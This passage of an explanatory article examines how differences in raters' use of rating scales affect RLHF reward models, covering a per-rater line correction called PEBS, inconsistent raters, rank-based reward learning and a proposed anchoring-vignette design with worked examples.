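PEBS reduced the error by 8.58% compared with using one line for everyone. Most of the reduction came from the offsets, which lowered the error by 7.46% on their own. Slopes alone lowered it by only 0.74%.

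This test is somewhat easy, because a hidden rating could come from the same conversation as the ratings used to fit the line. When Raj hid whole conversations instead, the reduction was 5.88%, which is a better guide to how the method would perform on a new topic. A competing method that sorts raters into learned types achieved a reduction of 8.13% on that test, but it needs more computation per prediction.

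The predictions got worse for 28.1% of raters. Raj warns that shrinkage is strongest for people with few ratings, so it could erase real differences in groups that contributed little data. With about three ratings per person, PEBS did worse than fitting one line for everyone, and it became useful at about five.

Age, region, education, political orientation and English fluency had no clear relationship with either the offset or the slope. Gender had a clear relationship only with the offset, and it accounted for less than 2% of the variation. A developer therefore couldn't replace each rater's line with a line for their demographic group, which is how a threshold model such as CHOPIT would make the correction.

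### Why accuracy on pairs stays the same

The reward model gave the rater's preferred answer the higher score in 68.34% of pairs, both before and after the correction. This is expected, because a straight line with a positive slope can't change which of two answers scores higher. One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope, but this didn't affect the measured accuracy.

PEBS therefore doesn't help a system choose the best of several drafts, but it changes how far apart their scores are, which matters for training methods that use the size of the difference. When Raj used the corrected scores to predict choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, the average penalty fell by 5.7%. The median change was close to zero, so a minority of cases produced the gain. Raj says these cases involved raters with unusual offsets, but the slopes must have produced the change, because an offset cancels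 when the same person judges both answers.

Some evidence suggests that the correction helps further training. Raj relabeled preference pairs using the corrected scores and trained new systems on them. This raised accuracy on pairs from new raters by 8.8 percentage points for one system and 12.9 for another. The 8.8-point gain comes from a single training run.

Raj also tested PEBS with other base models, the language models that developers turn into reward models. PEBS improved predictions for all three base models tested on PRISM. The failures occurred on HelpSteer2, a dataset that scores answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. It doesn't identify individual raters, so Raj treated the five criteria as five raters. For reward models trained on coherence, PEBS reduced coherence error by 42% with Phi-3-medium but increased it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by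 110% with Yi-1.5-34B.

The two reward models that failed gave nearly all answers similar coherence scores, which leaves little variation for fitting a line. These failures show that the correction depends on the underlying reward model, but they provide little evidence about human raters.

### What a high offset can mean

Before fitting each line, Raj subtracts the average score of the answers that the person rated. This makes the offset equal to the person's average rating. A person's average can be high because they rate generously, because they like chatbots, or because they happened to get better answers. In PRISM, where people wrote their own prompts, the offset doesn't distinguish between these causes.

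Offsets improved the predictions even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they carried no information about the answers. Much of the gain therefore comes from the fact that people who gave high ratings before tend to do so again.

When everyone rates the same items, differences in their averages can't come from seeing different items, which rules out one of the three explanations. In PluriHarms, another dataset that Raj used, 100 people gave 15,000 ratings of how harmful 150 prompts are, about as many as if everyone had rated every prompt. PEBS still reduced the error on this dataset by 9.66%. But a person with a low average may use low numbers for everything, or may think that fewer of the prompts are harmful.

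### Narrow scale use or different tastes

Slopes have the same problem. Suppose a reward model gives three answers scores of 20, 50 and 80. Ben likes the answers exactly that much, but he reports a liking of w as 20 + 0.5w, so his ratings are closer together. Nora's ratings match her liking, but she cares less about the qualities the reward model rewards.

| Reward model's score | Ben's liking | Ben's rating | Nora's liking | Nora's rating |
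|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 80 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Ben and Nora both have a slope of 0.5 and the same offset. If developers convert their ratings to the reward model's scale, they double the differences between each person's ratings. This is right for Ben, but it makes Nora's mild preference look strong. More ratings of this kind wouldn't help, because Ben and Nora would keep giving the same numbers.

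In general, let b be a rater's stretch, and let ρ be how much their liking rises when the reward model's score rises by 1. The slope is then

α = bρ

Ben has a b of 0.5 and a ρ of 1, while Nora has a b of 1 and a ρ of 0.5, so the product of b and ρ is 0.5 for both. Ordinary ratings identify only this product, much as self-ratings in the threshold model identify only the difference between a person's level and their thresholds.

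The scatter around each line can help distinguish tastes that the reward model misses from a squeezed use of the scale. Someone with strong tastes of this kind will often rate answers far from their line, while Ben's squeeze bunches all his ratings together, including the unexpected ones. But careless raters' answers also scatter widely. Using the scatter to estimate the stretch would require assuming that everyone's liking varies equally, which is the assumption behind standardising each person's answers.

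When Raj presents PEBS as a correction, he treats differences in slope as differences in how raters use the scale, separate from disagreement about content. But he also says that differences in values account for most of the variation in slopes in PRISM. His evidence is that the slopes vary much more than random error would produce, with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 16. This is good evidence that raters' slopes really differ, but it doesn't show that values are the reason, because stable differences in scale use would give the same ratio.

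PRISM probably contains both differences in what people prefer and differences in how they use the scale. Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences differed even when their prompts were nearly identical, as when seven religious and seven irreligious people asked "Does God exist?" These people are likely to have wanted different answers, and just as likely to have used the slider differently.

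A developer can use Nora's line to predict her ratings whatever the reason for her slope. But the reason matters when developers convert ratings to a common scale before training on them, or add predicted satisfaction across people. A correction that treats every low slope as narrow scale use would give extra weight to people who don't much care about what the reward model measures.

### Raters without a settled opinion

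Some ratings may reflect neither a rater's taste nor how they use the scale. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether ratings measure preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a system with a reward model based on people's judgements. The paper draws on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion on, form opinions on the spot, and understand the same question in different ways. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) takes a similar view and treats these judgements as survey measurements.

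Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in PRISM where the same person had rated nearly identical prompts and answers. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers then examined the 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical and, based on their own reading of the conversations, classified 25 as ratings without any real preference behind them. But a person with a stable opinion could also give different ratings if they had changed how they used the scale.

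A limit of 15 points also treats raters unequally. Suppose Ana's and Ben's opinions of an answer both change by 20 points between two occasions. Ana's rating changes by 20, so she counts as inconsistent, while Ben's changes by 10, so he doesn't. Removing inconsistent raters could therefore remove people who use more of the scale.

The paper's most striking result is that the more consistent half of the raters in PluriHarms gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average, and that removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more permissive. However, someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so scale use may explain part of the link. The researchers leave open whether removing or down-weighting the inconsistent raters would produce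 a better reward model.

They also describe a problem that consistency checks can't find. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on, and each can apply their own meaning consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend testing for differential item functioning or interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria. If raters differ in this way, developers should rewrite the question, because fitting a separate line for each rater would only predict answers to different questions more accurately.

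### Using only the order of each person's ratings

Instead of estimating scale use, developers can discard the part of each rating that depends on it. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, train a reward model on the order of a person's ratings. They work with clips of simulated robots, which people sort into categories numbered from 0 upwards. Training repeats these steps:

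1. Draw one clip from each category.
2. Have the reward model score the clips and rank them from 0 upwards.
3. Compare each clip's rank with its category, and adjust the reward model to reduce the average squared difference.

Suppose a person put three clips in categories 1, 2 and 0, and the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is [(0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²] / 3 = 0.67. It falls to zero when the ranks match the categories. The researchers use ranks that change smoothly with the scores so that the network can learn gradually.

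The loss is the same whether the gap between two categories represents a small or a large difference in quality. A rater's shift, stretch and curve don't affect it, just as they don't affect pairwise comparisons. If ratings contain random error, the method can still learn the right order as long as better clips get higher ratings on average.

Eight people tried the method by rating clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping, or both. They could choose their own scale and add a lower category if they later saw something worse, and they ended up with 4 to 12 categories. Kharyal and colleagues trained reward models on 100 ratings from each person, then used the models to train new robots. The hopping robots scored 1,410 on average, compared with 724 for an earlier method that sets boundaries between categories and pulls all the clips in a category towards its middle.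 The new method also did better with the robot arm.

The study is small, and each person had separate reward models, so it didn't test how well the method combines raters. Developers could extend it to a shared reward model by ranking each answer only against others rated by the same person. This would also rank answers to different prompts against each other, which comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't do. But it requires each person to use the scale the same way throughout, and it discards information about how much better one answer is than another.

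Evaluators of machine translation have often kept ratings on a 0 to 100 scale and standardised them for each person. This removes a real difference if one person happened to get better translations than another. Evaluators can avoid that by having everyone score a shared calibration set and calculating each person's average and spread from that set alone.

A shared set works well if people largely agree on how good each item is, which is more plausible for a translation's accuracy than for an answer about abortion. For chatbot answers, differences in how people rate a shared set would still reflect both scale use and taste. If Ben and Nora both rated the three answers in the table, their ratings would have the same average and spread.

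### What vignettes for raters could look like

Telling Ben and Nora apart requires items whose level they agree on. *Rating the Raters* (2026) comes close to providing them. It fixes the positions of hate-speech comments and the difficulty of the survey questions at values estimated from human ratings, then places language models on the same scale as the raters. But people can disagree about how hateful a comment is, so if a model's ratings depart from those values, the cause may be a different judgment of the comments rather than a different use of the scale.

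Anchoring vignettes could reduce this problem by describing how an answer worked out for a hypothetical user, without showing the answer. The design below is a proposal, and its examples are only illustrations:

- **Low.** Rosa asked how to fix her internet connection. The answer described a different router, and none of the steps worked. She gave up and paid a technician.
- **Middle.** One of the steps worked, but Rosa spent half an hour on others that didn't, and had to ask what two of the terms meant.
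- **High.** The first step worked. Rosa was back online within two minutes and had no further questions.

Raters would see only the outcome for Rosa, and would use their usual slider to say how good the answer was for her. They would have less reason to disagree than if they saw the answer itself, because a person who likes long answers might rate it higher than a person who likes short ones.

Suppose raters agree that the low and high vignettes are at levels 20 and 80.

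| | Low vignette | High vignette | Stretch (b) | Slope (α) | Taste (ρ = α / b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 30 | 60 | 30 / 60 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Nora | 20 | 80 | 60 / 60 = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The vignettes show that Ben uses a narrow range of the scale and Nora doesn't. Developers can convert Ben's 60 to 80 and leave Nora's 60 unchanged. The reward model would then learn from Nora's actual preferences.

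### The two assumptions for raters

Response consistency would mean that a person uses the slider the same way for Rosa's outcome as for the answers they normally rate. This could fail if people are lenient when rating Rosa's outcome but strict about answers to their own questions. As with the garden plans, this double standard affects the comparison of two answers rated by the same person only if it changes the stretch.

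A good set of vignettes should also cover the main kinds of prompt that people rate. In the American calibration study by Benjamin and colleagues, much of how people used the scale was specific to the topic, so vignettes about routers alone would be a poor guide to how people use the scale for political answers.

Vignette equivalence would mean that all raters see the same level in each outcome. A busy person might consider wasting half an hour nearly as bad as getting no solution, while someone else thinks only the solution counts. The person who takes "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive might not know how to rate the vignette about Rosa's router. Each set of vignettes should therefore cover one narrow criterion, such as whether the answer solved the problem, with separate sets for others, such as safety or tone.

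With three or more vignettes, developers could also apply a version of the distance test used on health vignettes. The middle vignette is especially useful because raters who disagree about wasted time will place it at different points between the other two.

Even good vignettes couldn't show whether Ben feels everything more strongly than Nora does.

### How many vignettes each rater needs

Estimating a rater's shift and stretch precisely takes many vignettes, and the shrinkage formula gives a rough number. The weights in the table show how much developers could rely on the estimate for an individual rater instead of the group average. They are based on the assumptions that vignettes for raters would be as informative as the questions in the American calibration study, and that raters' shifts and stretches vary as much as they did there.

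| Vignettes per rater | Standard error of the stretch | Weight on own stretch | Weight on own shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| 36 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Three vignettes would therefore give some information about how high a person's ratings sit, but very little about how widely they spread (the stretch). The stretch matters more when the same person rates both answers. Choosing vignettes that are further apart would help, because doubling the distances between them halves the standard error of the stretch.

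Eighteen vignettes would add about 40% to the ratings that a typical PRISM participant gave, which is probably too much. For a professional who rates 2,000 answers, they would add less than 1%. The developer could spread the vignettes over several weeks, which would also show whether the rater's use of the scale had changed. Projects with many occasional raters would do better to collect pairwise comparisons or use only the order of each person's ratings.

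Before relying on this design, developers should test it on something they can measure. For example, they could write vignettes about answers with a stated number of factual errors, ask people to rate the accuracy of real answers, and count the errors in those answers. If the correction works, the corrected ratings should correlate more strongly with the error counts than the uncorrected ratings do.

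Pairwise comparisons could then show whether the correction preserves real differences in taste. If Nora's corrected ratings are slightly higher for one answer than another, and Ben's are much higher for the same answer, she should choose it less often than he does, provided that their choices are equally noisy.
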